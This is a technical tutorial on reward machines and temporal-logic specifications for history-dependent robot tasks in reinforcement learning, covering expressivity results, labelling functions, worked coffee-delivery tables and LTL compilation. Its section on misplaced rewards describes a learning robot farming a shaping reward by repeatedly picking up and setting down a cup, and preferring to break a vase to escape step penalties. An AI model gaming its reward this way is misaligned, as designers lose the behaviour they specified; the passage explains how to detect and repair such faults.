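# Reward machines and temporal-logic specifications for robot tasks that depend on history

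## Rewards that depend on what has already happened

Reward machines and temporal-logic specifications are two related ways to state a robot's task when success depends on what happens along the way as well as on the final result. For example, a delivery robot may have to collect coffee before going to the office, or an inspection robot may have to visit four rooms in order. Both methods turn the task into a finite automaton, a machine with a small number of states that changes state as events occur and so tracks progress through the task. They are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard mathematical model in that field does not include the past, so both methods use the automaton's state to record the history the task depends on.

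### The standard model

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the robot starts each step in some state s, takes an action a, and lands in a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. It then receives a numerical reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier events don't affect the next state or the reward.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or odds over actions, for each state. The measure of a policy is its expected return, where the return of a run is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

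G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ usually lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

Learning takes less computation when the algorithm can ignore the past. Q-learning, a common algorithm, stores one number for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the return the robot can expect if it takes that action there and acts well afterwards. After every real step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. It doesn't use earlier steps because the next state and reward are assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

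### Two runs with the same last step

The running example comes from *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). A robot moves one cell at a time around an office floor drawn as a grid. It picks up coffee at the coffee machine, delivers it on reaching the office, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The task is to bring coffee to the office and never break a decoration. For now, the robot's state is just the cell it occupies.

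In one run, a robot visits the coffee machine, returns to the hall and steps east into the office. In another, it goes straight to the hall and steps east into the office without coffee. The last step is the same in both runs, with state "hall", action "east" and new state "office". A reward function that depends only on these three things must give that step the same reward in both runs. If the reward is 1, the robot receives 1 for arriving without coffee, and if it is 0, the robot receives nothing for delivering it. The task therefore calls for a history-dependent (non-Markovian) reward, one that depends on earlier states and actions as well as the present ones.

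One might hope to rescue the ordinary reward by splitting it, with something for the coffee and something for the office, so that the totals sort the runs. They do not. Put the coffee machine one step west of the hall and the office one step east. Let C be the discounted reward for a trip to the machine and back, and O the same for the office. Each trip takes two steps, so the totals are:

- coffee, then office: C + γ²O
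- office, then coffee: O + γ²C

With γ = 1, the two returns are equal. With γ between 0 and 1, the first is larger only if C is larger than O. But then a robot that visits the coffee machine twice and delivers nothing earns C + γ²C, which is more than either. No choice of step rewards therefore gives the correct run the highest return.

The policy has the same limitation as the reward. In the hall, the robot must turn west before it has coffee and east afterwards, but a policy based only on the robot's current cell can't distinguish the two cases.

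"Coffee before office" and "no decoration ever broken" are path properties, which are properties of a whole run that the last state alone may not reveal. Suppose the robot breaks a vase, a caretaker replaces it, and the robot then arrives with the coffee. The final state is identical to that of a run in which nothing broke, so any test of the final state gives both runs the same result.

An ordinary reward can include a penalty for the collision, since the collision is itself a step. But if the shortcut past the vase gains more than the penalty subtracts, the best policy is to break the vase. The robot also still receives the full reward for a delivery made after an accident. In the version by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot that has broken something can earn no further reward, and this rule requires a record of the accident.

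A reward is history-dependent only relative to a particular description of the state. If the robot has a cup sensor, "in the hall with a cup" and "in the hall without one" are different states, so an ordinary reward can separate the two runs. A camera does the same for the decoration if the debris stays on the floor in view. Extra sensors are not always enough, though. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove consider a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it, perhaps within the last k steps. A cup sensor cannot detect whether anyone asked.

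### What a Markov reward can express

The coffee example shows the problem on one floor plan. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied it in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only through a reward function. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each form, they prove that there is a combination of task and environment for which no Markov reward works.

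In their main counterexample, Bob makes one move in state s₀ and then one in state s₁, choosing between actions a₁ and a₂ each time. Alice wants him to choose a different action in each state, in either order. The rewards for a₁ and a₂ are x₁ and x₂ in s₀, and y₁ and y₂ in s₁.

| Run | Return | Alice's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, then a₂ | x₁ + γy₂ | good |
| a₂, then a₁ | x₂ + γy₁ | good |
| a₁, then a₁ | x₁ + γy₁ | bad |
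| a₂, then a₂ | x₂ + γy₂ | bad |

The two good returns have the same sum as the two bad ones, x₁ + x₂ + γ(y₁ + y₂). If both good runs had higher returns than both bad runs, the good returns would have a larger sum, so no such reward exists. One bit of memory solves this by recording Bob's first action, so that he can be rewarded in s₁ for taking the other action.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly all settings some of the sets had no Markov reward. They also give an efficient test, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. Their policies depend only on the current state, so a delivery task that needs a policy with memory fits best under their third form, the ranking of runs. The sums for coffee and office above are an example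 of this form.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, locate the exact point of failure. They start from preferences over whole histories and ask when a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can reproduce them. The answer is four classic axioms of rational choice under risk plus one new axiom about time. Together these force the value u of a history that opens with step t and continues as h to be r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Now take two continuations, A and B, after the same opening step. Their values differ by

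γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

The opening step can shrink the gap between A and B, but it cannot create one, as a coffee-fetching task requires. Suppose A is a walk to the office and B is an equally long walk to a window. Both are worthless for a robot without coffee, but after a stop at the coffee machine, only A completes the task.

Using several reward signals at once helps with part of the problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies has a set of reward signals that characterises it. But these policies depend only on the given states, so the robot in the hall still cannot tell whether it has been to the coffee machine.

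### Three ways to supply the memory

The most direct remedy is to let the state be the full history so far, which makes any reward Markovian. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the value of the history. They add that this generally requires complete memory of the history, which a bounded agent may not have. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length. Four possible moves over twenty steps give more than a trillion sequences, and a robot that almost never meets the same history twice has little chance to learn from any of them. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a sensible target for learning.

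A second option is a recurrent neural network, which passes a vector of numbers from each step to the next and learns during training what to store in it. This suits problems where nobody knows in advance which past events matter. In the delivery task the designer does know, so it seems wasteful to make the network learn the rule from occasional rewards. An engineer also cannot easily check whether the stored vector records that the robot has coffee. The network gives memory only to the policy, so computing the history-dependent reward during training still requires a separate record of past events.

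The third remedy, discussed below, is a small finite memory that stores only the facts the task depends on. The delivery robot needs only four memory states: no coffee yet, coffee in hand, something broken, and coffee delivered. On a floor of 100 cells, there are at most 400 combinations of cell and memory state. The reward is Markovian again over these combinations, so ordinary algorithms apply. The designer defines the memory explicitly, so people can inspect it, and the same memory can be used to compute the reward and inform the policy.

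The machine's memory is limited. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that a finite machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions describe. These patterns can include sequences, loops and conditions, but they can't capture a reward that depends on how many times the robot has visited a room if the count has no upper bound. This is seldom a serious loss for errands and patrols. A greater difficulty is that someone must know the rule and state it correctly.

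### From program verification to reward machines

Temporal-logic specifications began with computer programs. Pnueli (1977) presented formal systems for reasoning about how a program behaves over time, including one adapted from philosophers' tense logic. He focused particularly on proving that something eventually happens. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", developed from that paper.

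Planning researchers were working on goals that extend over time by the end of the 1980s, but Bacchus and colleagues found in 1996 that nobody had yet used them to generate policies for MDPs. They attached rewards to formulas in a version of LTL that describes the past, reasoning that a reward should depend on what has actually happened. One formula rewards reaching a goal at any time after a command. Three formulas together can give a larger reward for a faster response, with r₁ + r₂ + r₃ if the goal follows in one step, r₂ + r₃ if it follows in two, and r₃ alone if it follows in three.

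Their main result is an algorithm that builds the memory automatically. For each reward formula, it works out what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to hold now, then repeats this for each new condition until no more appear. It then attaches to each state a label that records only the relevant facts. For example, if the reward is for "Q now, and P two steps ago" and P and Q are the only facts in the world, the four basic states become twelve labelled states. Bacchus and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the enlarged MDP yields an optimal policy for the original problem.

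Tracking the history that the reward formulas refer to can multiply the number of states by up to 2ᴸ, where L is the formulas' total length. Some of that growth is unavoidable. For example, a reward for "P held n steps ago" requires the robot to remember whether P held at each of the last n steps, which makes 2ⁿ possible records.

This work was on planning, where the designer supplies the MDP's probabilities. Researchers later applied temporal logic to robots that learn by trial and error. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) singles out a logic for robotic control that Li and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its basic statements are inequalities on the robot's continuous state, such as "this distance is below that threshold".

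Reward machines followed in 2018. Toro Icarte and colleagues observed that a person programs a robot's reward, rather than the robot perceiving it in the world, yet the learning algorithm usually can't see the program. They proposed writing the reward as a finite-state machine and letting the algorithm use its structure, so that it can treat coffee delivery as a task with two stages. Reward machines and temporal-logic approaches have since largely merged, because software can translate many temporal-logic formulas into reward machines.

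Current work tries to make the specifications richer. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the logic's yes-or-no verdict with a graded one, so that the robot receives frequent feedback instead of a single reward at the end. Olivieri and colleagues change the basic statements from which formulas are built. Their example is a warehouse robot that must be within a certain distance of a shelf position, with item H123, at a weight below 10. In most earlier systems, a programmer writes a separate detector for each such condition. They object that these detectors are prone to error, hard to reuse for another task, and opaque to anyone who reads the formula.

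## Naming the events and writing a reward machine by hand

At each step, a reward machine takes as input a short list of named facts, such as "coffee" or "office", rather than the robot's camera images or wheel speeds. The designer therefore has to choose these facts and write a detector for each one before writing the machine that turns them into rewards.

### From sensor readings to labels

A proposition is a named yes-or-no fact about the world. The labelling function, L, maps each step of the robot's experience to the set of propositions that are true on that step. Toro Icarte and colleagues write it as

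L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ

Here S is the set of environment states, A the set of actions, P the set of propositions, and 2ᴾ the set of all subsets of P. The delivery robot needs three propositions. "Coffee" is true when a step ends at the coffee machine, where the robot picks up a cup. "Office" is true when a step ends in the office, and "decoration" when it ends on a decoration. A step into the office has the label set {office}, and a step into an empty corridor has the empty set, {}. The trace of a run is the sequence of its label sets.

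In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) let L depend only on the new state. That is enough for "in the office", but not for "has just entered the office", which also depends on where the robot was before.

On a grid, a detector only has to compare coordinates, but on a robot with legs or a gripper, someone has to decide when each proposition becomes true or false. DeFazio and Zhang (2021), in *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, specify the gaits of a simulated four-legged robot with four propositions, each stating that a particular foot is in the air. They count a foot as raised only when it is at least 0.05 metres above the ground, so that the robot lifts its feet clear. The threshold is part of the task, because with a much lower one a shuffle would satisfy the same machine.

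Contact detectors often combine several tests. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025), a foot counts as hitting its target if it presses down with at least 5 newtons within 7.5 centimetres of the target, when the gait calls for that foot to be on the ground. Checking both force and position rules out feet swinging over the target and footfalls elsewhere.

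Some facts can't easily be detected by applying a threshold to a measurement. *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning* (2021) detects "the hand has grabbed the cube" with an image classifier trained on 6,400 labelled pictures from ten sessions. Each session had 200 pictures of success and 440 of failure, because a robot fails more often than it succeeds while learning.

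The robot can't make every proposition true by moving. *Reactive Temporal Logic-based Planning and Control for Interactive Robotic Tasks* (Nawaz, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates controllable propositions, which depend only on the robot's own state, from uncontrollable ones. In the paper, a robot arm wipes a whiteboard, and the uncontrollable propositions include whether the camera detects a stain and whether someone has knocked the eraser from the arm's grip. For the delivery robot, "office" is controllable and "someone has asked for coffee" is not.

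### Timing and overlap

A proposition can describe a momentary event or a lasting condition. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) includes this distinction in its instructions for a language model that helps set up reward machines, and the distinction is just as useful to a person writing one by hand. In the paper's drawer task, "drawer open" stays true until something closes the drawer. In its collection task, "picked up the red ball" is true for only one step.

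The transitions a machine needs depend on whether a proposition names an event or a lasting condition. If "coffee" means that the robot has just picked up a cup, the machine moves to "coffee in hand" and stays there, even if a passer-by takes the cup. If it means "holding a cup", the designer can add a transition back to "no coffee" that the machine takes when the proposition becomes false. Parac and Ardon ask for such backward transitions wherever progress depends on a lasting condition that can later fail, and for none after one-off events.

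When a task requires repeated visits, a condition that stays true for several steps can make one visit count as several. For example, if the machine for "go to the copier twice" advances one state at every step where "at the copier" is true, a robot can complete the task by arriving once and standing still for a second step. The designer can use "has just arrived at the copier" instead, or add a machine state that waits for the robot to leave.

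Two propositions can also be true on the same step. If the office has its own coffee machine, a single step can produce {coffee, office}, and the designer has to decide whether that counts as a delivery. Toro Icarte and colleagues use eight propositions for the office floor, which allow 256 label sets. The designer doesn't need to list them all, because each transition has a guard, a logical formula that the label set must satisfy. For example, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows a reward machine for the coffee task that includes the guard "coffee and not office and not decoration".

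In each machine state, every label set must satisfy at least one outgoing guard, and no label set may satisfy guards that lead to different states. Krug and Neider require both conditions for their own kind of machine. Designers often leave the "otherwise" transition out of a diagram, so when a label set satisfies none of the guards shown, the machine usually stays in the same state and gives reward 0.

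An event can also begin and end between two readings. Nawaz and colleagues assume the robot's state is observable at every moment but update the propositions only at discrete times. Their task planner takes a reading every 5 milliseconds, or 200 times a second. A delivery robot that computed labels ten times a second would miss a 50-millisecond brush against a vase about half the time. In DeFazio and Zhang's simulation, the policy acts 24 times a second while the physics advances 240 times, so a detector that ran once per action would skip nine of every ten physics steps. A simple remedy is to run the detector at the faster rate and hold any event it finds until the machine next takes a label. Detectors that give wrong answers even when they run on time are a separate, larger problem.

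### When the vocabulary is too coarse

Suppose the designer has one proposition, "drinks machine", for both the coffee machine and the tea machine. One robot fetches coffee and another fetches tea, and both then go to the office. Their traces are identical:

{drinks machine}, {}, {office}

A reward machine receives information about events only through the labels, so it passes through the same states in both runs. If its rewards depend only on the labels, the rewards are also the same. Adding states to the machine cannot help, because the labels don't distinguish coffee from tea.

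Even a task that doesn't depend on history can fail in this way. Krug and Neider give the example of a reward for reaching one particular state. If that state has no label of its own, no reward machine driven by labels can give the correct reward. In general, according to Parac and colleagues, the labels must keep enough information to determine from the trace both the reward and whether the run has ended. A designer can test this by writing down pairs of runs that should earn different rewards and checking that their traces differ.

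An algorithm can do some of this checking when a model of the robot and its surroundings is available. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2014) describes a method for use with software that builds a controller from a temporal-logic specification. When the software finds no controller, it produces a counterexample, which the method uses to identify sensors the designer should add.

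Adding every conceivable proposition is a poor safeguard, because someone has to write and test a detector for each one, and each one doubles the number of possible label sets. Parac and Ardon advise distinguishing exactly the objects and attributes that the tasks distinguish. They also rule out pairs of propositions that negate each other, and propositions that keep a count, since the machine's states already record progress.

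This advice works best for a fixed list of tasks. Krug and Neider object that a labelling function has to be general enough for many tasks yet specific enough for each one, so designers must either keep extending it or anticipate everything at the start. Their alternative, the symbolic reward machine, has guards that test the raw state, such as whether a coordinate lies between two values. This removes the separate labelling function, but a person or a learning algorithm still has to find the thresholds, and a guard that depends on a camera image would be much harder to write than one that depends on a position.

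### The parts of a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine by five parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states
- u₀, the state in U where every run starts
- F, a finite set of terminal states, separate from U, which end the run
- δᵤ, the transition function, which takes a machine state and a label set and gives the next machine state
- δᵣ, the reward function, which gives each machine state in U its own ordinary reward function over s, a and s′

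The last part lets the reward depend on details that the labels omit. In one of their experiments, a simulated running robot with six joints loses a small amount of reward on every step, depending on the force it applies. That amount varies continuously, so a finite set of labels can't express it exactly.

Many tasks need only a simple reward machine, in which δᵣ maps the machine state and the label set to a number. Given a labelling function, a designer can rewrite a simple machine in the full form without changing its rewards.

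Each time the robot acts, L computes the label set from s, a and s′. The current machine state and the label set together determine the reward and the next machine state. Many later papers, including *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020), also separate an accepting state, which marks success, from a rejecting state, which marks a run that has ended without success.

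### The coffee machine, step by step

The task "coffee, then office, never a decoration" needs two ordinary states and two terminal ones. The rewards below come from Toro Icarte and colleagues.

| Machine state | Guard | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | decoration | broken (end) | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee and not decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | otherwise | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | decoration | broken (end) | 0 |
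| u₁ | office and not decoration | delivered (end) | 1 |
| u₁ | otherwise | u₁ | 0 |

The three propositions give eight label sets, and each fits exactly one row for u₀ and one for u₁. "Decoration" takes priority, so a robot that enters the office and breaks a vase on the same step earns no reward. If {coffee, office} occurs in u₀, the machine moves to u₁, and the robot earns its reward on the next step that ends in the office. To count the delivery immediately, the designer would add a row from u₀ to "delivered".

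The test runs start in the hall and use the earlier layout, with the coffee machine to the west and the office to the east, but add a vase one step north. Each cell of the next table gives the label set, the reward machine's state after the step and the reward.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: west, east, east | {coffee}, u₁, 0 | {}, u₁, 0 | {office}, delivered, 1 |
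| Wrong order: east, west, west | {office}, u₀, 0 | {}, u₀, 0 | {coffee}, u₁, 0 |
| Breakage: west, east, north | {coffee}, u₁, 0 | {}, u₁, 0 | {decoration}, broken, 0 |

The step from the hall into the office earns 1 in the successful run, where the machine is in u₁, and 0 in the wrong-order run, where it is in u₀.

Visiting the office before getting coffee only delays the reward here. The robot has its coffee after step 3 and earns the reward two steps further east. At γ = 0.9, the return is 0.66 for the five-step run and 0.81 for the three-step run. If an early visit to the office should count as failure, the designer can add a transition from u₀ to a rejecting state. Parac and Ardon call for such transitions in strictly ordered collection tasks where the robot cannot undo a pickup.

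Definitions also differ on whether the initial state has a label. Parac and colleagues begin the trace with a label set for the initial state, before any action. Toro Icarte and colleagues label steps instead, so a robot that starts at the coffee machine has no coffee until a later step ends there.

### A patrol with no end

For a task that never finishes, the set F is empty. One of Toro Icarte and colleagues' office tasks is to patrol four marked locations, A, B, C and D. An endless version of this patrol, without the rule about decorations, needs four states, one for each possible next location.

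| Machine state | Guard | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait for A | A | wait for B | 0 |
| wait for B | B | wait for C | 0 |
| wait for C | C | wait for D | 0 |
| wait for D | D | wait for A | 1 |

Any other label leaves the machine in its current state and gives a reward of 0. A robot that visits A, B, C and D in turn earns 1 for every four visits. This matches Parac and Ardon's rule for cyclic tasks, which is to return to the initial state and give 1 for each completed cycle.

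The machine also rewards a robot that goes round the wrong way. In the order D, C, B, A, every third visit advances the machine, so the robot earns 1 for every twelve visits. The correct direction is still better if the steps between locations are equal. A designer who wants to forbid the reverse order has to add transitions that send the machine back to the start, or to a rejecting state, when the robot reaches the wrong location.

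DeFazio and Zhang specify a trot with an even smaller loop of two states. The machine leaves the first state when the front-left and back-right feet are in the air and the other two are on the ground, and it leaves the second when the two pairs have swapped positions. The designer can specify a pacing or bounding gait with the same two states by changing which feet appear in the guards.

### What a finite machine can express

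A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can also express rewards that depend on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. The expression for the coffee task is any number of steps without a decoration, then coffee, then any number of steps without a decoration, then the office. Regular expressions can also use choice to describe collecting coffee and mail in either order, and repetition to describe the patrol.

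The limit on counting mentioned earlier follows from the finite number of states. Suppose people can order any number of cups of coffee, and the robot should earn a reward when its deliveries match the orders. If a machine has k states, then at least two of the k + 1 traces with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k orders must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are the traces with 3 and 5 orders. After three deliveries, the robot has finished in the first case but not in the second. The machine can't distinguish the two cases because it has received the same labels from the same state in both.

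A fixed limit makes it possible to count with a reward machine, but writing the machine by hand can still take a lot of work. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that a designer can build a machine for any particular number N, although large ranges need many states and transitions. If there are never more than 20 open orders, 21 states can record how many remain. With three kinds of drink and up to 20 open orders for each, the machine needs 21³, or 9,261, states.

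Several extensions add other kinds of memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters that the machine can raise and lower, but not below zero. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, where the last item stored is the first to come out. This suits tasks such as returning objects in the reverse of the order the robot took them. The monitors in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* can store values in variables. Because this memory may have no fixed limit, a learning algorithm can no longer keep a finite table with an entry for every memory state.

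Time limits also require memory, which can be kept in the machine or in the labelling function. An ordinary machine can express "wipe the stain within five seconds" by advancing one state per time step, but at 200 steps a second it would need about a thousand states. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) instead lets the labelling function take the whole history of the run, so that a timed condition can serve as a single proposition. This keeps the machine small by moving the memory into the labelling function. However, the machine state no longer holds everything relevant about the past, so a policy that depends only on the environment state and the machine state may lack necessary information.

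### Rewards in the wrong place

A reward machine can track the task perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that designers may forget to penalise an unwanted change or may leave an unintended way to earn rewards, and that reward machines do not in general solve these problems.

Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot a cup sensor, so "holding" replaces "coffee" as a lasting condition. If the robot puts the cup down, the machine returns from u₁ to u₀. To encourage the robot early on, the designer also attaches a reward of 0.5 to the transition from u₀ to u₁. A robot can now stand at the coffee machine and pick the cup up, put it down, and pick it up again. At γ = 0.9, this returns

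0.5 + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ⁴ + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

Collecting the cup and delivering it gives a return of 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31, which is less than the agent can get by never delivering, so the best policy is never to deliver. In the training records, the average return rises while the number of deliveries stays near zero and the machine state alternates between u₀ and u₁.

The review checklist in *ARM-FM* (2025), which uses language models to generate reward machines, includes checks for unreachable states and unintentional loops. But the loop in this example is intentional, since the robot can lose its cup. A more useful check is to add up the rewards around every loop. If the total is positive, the robot can keep earning reward by repeating the loop, which is appropriate for a patrol but not for a delivery.

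The simplest fix is to remove the 0.5 and give the whole reward on delivery. A designer who wants to keep the 0.5 can penalize the robot for putting the cup down, but the penalty has to be at least 0.5/γ, or about 0.56 at γ = 0.9. The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so a penalty of 0.5 would count for only 0.45, and each cycle would still earn a net reward. Reward shaping, a training method, balances rewards and penalties in this way systematically.

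DeFazio and Zhang wanted to keep their loop because walking consists of repeating it. They multiply the bonus for each change of feet by a measure of how far the robot has just moved forward, so stepping on the spot earns no bonus and stepping backwards earns a negative one.

The other common fault appears in the first table for the coffee task, where breaking a decoration and never finishing both earn 0. Breaking something ends the run, so the robot loses whatever reward it could still expect to earn. For a robot two steps from the office with a 90% chance of delivering, that loss is about 0.81. With a 1% chance, perhaps because the robot has barely begun to learn or the office door is usually shut, the loss is about 0.009, and the robot has almost no reason to be careful.

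A small penalty for each step, which designers often add to discourage delay, makes this worse. With a penalty of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.9, a robot that never delivers loses a discounted total of 0.1. Breaking a vase ends the run and stops the penalties, so the robot scores better by breaking one early than by continuing without delivering.

The average reward also may not show why runs failed. If 70 runs in 100 earn 1 and the other 30 earn 0, those 30 may all have run out of time or may all have broken something. Recording each run's final machine state shows which, provided that "broken" and "delivered" are separate terminal states.

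We can fix this with a reward of −1 on both transitions to "broken". Shaping can't replace this penalty, because shaping's guarantee requires every terminal state, good or bad, to have the same potential. The next table shows the three traces rerun with the cup sensor, plus the run that picks the cup up and puts it down. The two repairs change only the rewards, not the transitions.

| Run | Labels | Machine states | Rewards before | Rewards after |
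|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | {holding}, {holding}, {holding, office} | u₁, u₁, delivered | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Wrong order | {office}, {}, {holding} | u₀, u₀, u₁ | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Breakage | {holding}, {holding}, {holding, decoration} | u₁, u₁, broken | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −1 |
| Up and down | {holding}, {}, {holding} | u₁, u₀, u₁ | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Before the repairs, a robot that broke the vase earned as much as one that had merely gone to the office too early. The "up and down" run looked harmless over three steps because it earned less than success, but it earned more than success as it continued. A designer testing a machine on short traces should therefore repeat each loop several times.

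The penalty can also make a robot too cautious. For example, a robot early in training might be two steps from the office. If it moves, it has a 1% chance of delivering and a 5% chance of breaking something. Moving is therefore worth about −0.04 and standing still is worth 0, so the robot does better by not moving.

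## Writing the task in temporal logic and compiling it to an automaton

To draw a reward machine by hand, a designer has to decide how the machine responds to every label set in every state. The designer can instead write the task as a temporal logic formula, which takes one line for the whole delivery task, and let software build the machine.

### The operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. A formula is true or false at a given step of a trace. If p and q are any two formulas, then at step t:

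- X p ("next") is true if p is true at step t + 1.
- F p ("eventually") is true if p is true at step t or at some later step.
- G p ("always") is true if p is true at step t and at every later step.
- p U q ("until") is true if q is true at step t or later, and p is true at every step from t until then.

Only X and U are basic. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for "not F not p".

At the first step of the trace {coffee}, {}, {office}, "F office" is true. "X office" is false because the second label set is empty. "(not office) U coffee" is true because coffee comes on the first step, so there is no earlier step when the robot must be out of the office. Until also requires its second part to happen, so a robot that never fetches coffee fails this formula even if it stays out of the office forever.

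LTL describes infinite traces, while LTLf uses the same operators to describe finite ones, which suits tasks that end. At the last step of a finite trace, X p ("p holds at the next step") is false for every p, because there is no next step. Olivieri and colleagues define a weaker "next" as "not X not p", which is true at the last step.

A formula can mean something very different on a finite trace than on an infinite one. On an infinite trace, "G F charger" means that the robot visits the charger infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that the robot is at the charger on the last step, because the formula requires a charger visit at or after every step, including the last.

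Some formulas can be decided after finitely many steps even when the trace is infinite. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) single out two such kinds in *LTL and Beyond*. "F(coffee and F office)" is co-safe, meaning that some finite beginning guarantees success whatever follows. "G not decoration" is safe, meaning that a finite beginning can prove failure but none can prove success. A delivery robot has to satisfy both formulas, so on an infinite trace it could deliver the coffee and still fail later by breaking a decoration.

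### Formulas for common robot tasks

| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Visit a place | F office |
| Visit two places in sequence | F(coffee and F office) |
| Stay out of one place until after another | (not office) U coffee |
| Avoid something | G not decoration |
| Patrol forever | G F A and G F B |
| Respond to requests | G(request → F delivered) |
| Go somewhere and stay | F G charger |

Several of these formulas allow more than their English descriptions suggest. In the response formula, one delivery answers every earlier request, so a single cup satisfies it even if three people have ordered coffee. This is another form of the counting limit of finite machines.

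The patrol formula doesn't fix an order. Nesting the visits, as in "G F(A and F B)", changes nothing, because any robot that visits both rooms forever also visits B after each visit to A. To make the robot alternate, a designer can add

G(A → X((not A) U B)) and G(B → X((not B) U A)).

Here "A" has to mean "has just arrived at A". If it meant "is at A", a robot that stood in the room for two steps would break the rule.

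Camacho and colleagues give further examples from a game in which a character gathers materials and avoids zombies. They write "if it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" as G(night → in shelter). The formula needs no "until" because the rule applies at every step of the night. A character still outside on the first step of the night has already failed.

### The delivery formula and what it permits

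The running example becomes

F(coffee and F office) and G not decoration.

The run {coffee}, {}, {office} satisfies it, and any run with a decoration in its labels does not. But {office}, {}, {coffee}, {}, {office} satisfies it too, because the formula requires an office visit after the coffee and doesn't restrict earlier visits. To rule out office visits before the coffee, the designer can add "(not office) U coffee". The robot then fails on the first step of that run, when it enters the office without coffee.

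A step labelled {coffee, office} also satisfies the formula as a complete delivery, because "eventually" includes the present step. In that case, the reward machine in the previous section required a further visit to the office. The formula "F(coffee and X F office)" also requires one, because X makes "F office" apply from the next step.

### From formula to machine by progression

Progression is a way to rewrite a formula after each label set so that it describes only what remains to be done. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, use it to speed up learning over several tasks. It works forwards in time, whereas the algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues worked backwards from what must have been true one step earlier. The rules are:

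- A proposition becomes "true" if the label set contains it and "false" otherwise.
- "And", "or" and "not" stay in place while their parts change.
- X p becomes p.
- F p becomes (p rewritten) or F p.
- G p becomes (p rewritten) and G p.
- p U q becomes (q rewritten) or ((p rewritten) and p U q).

Suppose the first label set is {coffee}. Inside "F(coffee and F office)", "coffee" becomes "true" and "F office" becomes "false or F office", which is just "F office". The rule for F then gives

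F office or F(coffee and F office).

Any run that satisfies the second half also satisfies the first, so the two halves simplify to "F office". "G not decoration" becomes "true and G not decoration", which is equivalent to the original formula. The remaining task is "F office and G not decoration".

If the first label set is {} or {office}, the original formula is unchanged. Any label set that contains a decoration reduces it to "false". The software applies every label set to each new remainder in the same way until no new remainders appear, and makes each distinct remainder a machine state.

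| State | What remains | Neither | Coffee only | Office only | Both | Any with decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | F(coffee and F office) and G not decoration | u₀ | u₁ | u₀ | u₂ | failed |
| u₁ | F office and G not decoration | u₁ | u₁ | u₂ | u₂ | failed |
| u₂ | G not decoration | u₂ | u₂ | u₂ | u₂ | failed |
| failed | false | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Without simplification, each further cup of coffee would add another copy of "F office" to the remaining formula, and the list of states would never end. If the software removes exact repeats but misses less obvious equivalences, the machine will still be correct but have more states than necessary.

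Adding "(not office) U coffee" to the formula changes one cell of this table. From u₀, a label set with the office and no coffee now leads to "failed". The designer doesn't have to find that cell. However, breaking a vase and visiting the office too early both leave the remainder "false", so they lead to the same state, and the designer can't distinguish the two failures from a log of final states. A designer who needs to do so can compile the two rules separately.

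For LTLf, the accepting states are those whose remainder is true if the run stops there. With no steps left, "F office" is false and "G not decoration" is true, so u₂ is the only accepting state. For X on finite traces, the remainder must also record that another step has to follow.

### Attaching the rewards

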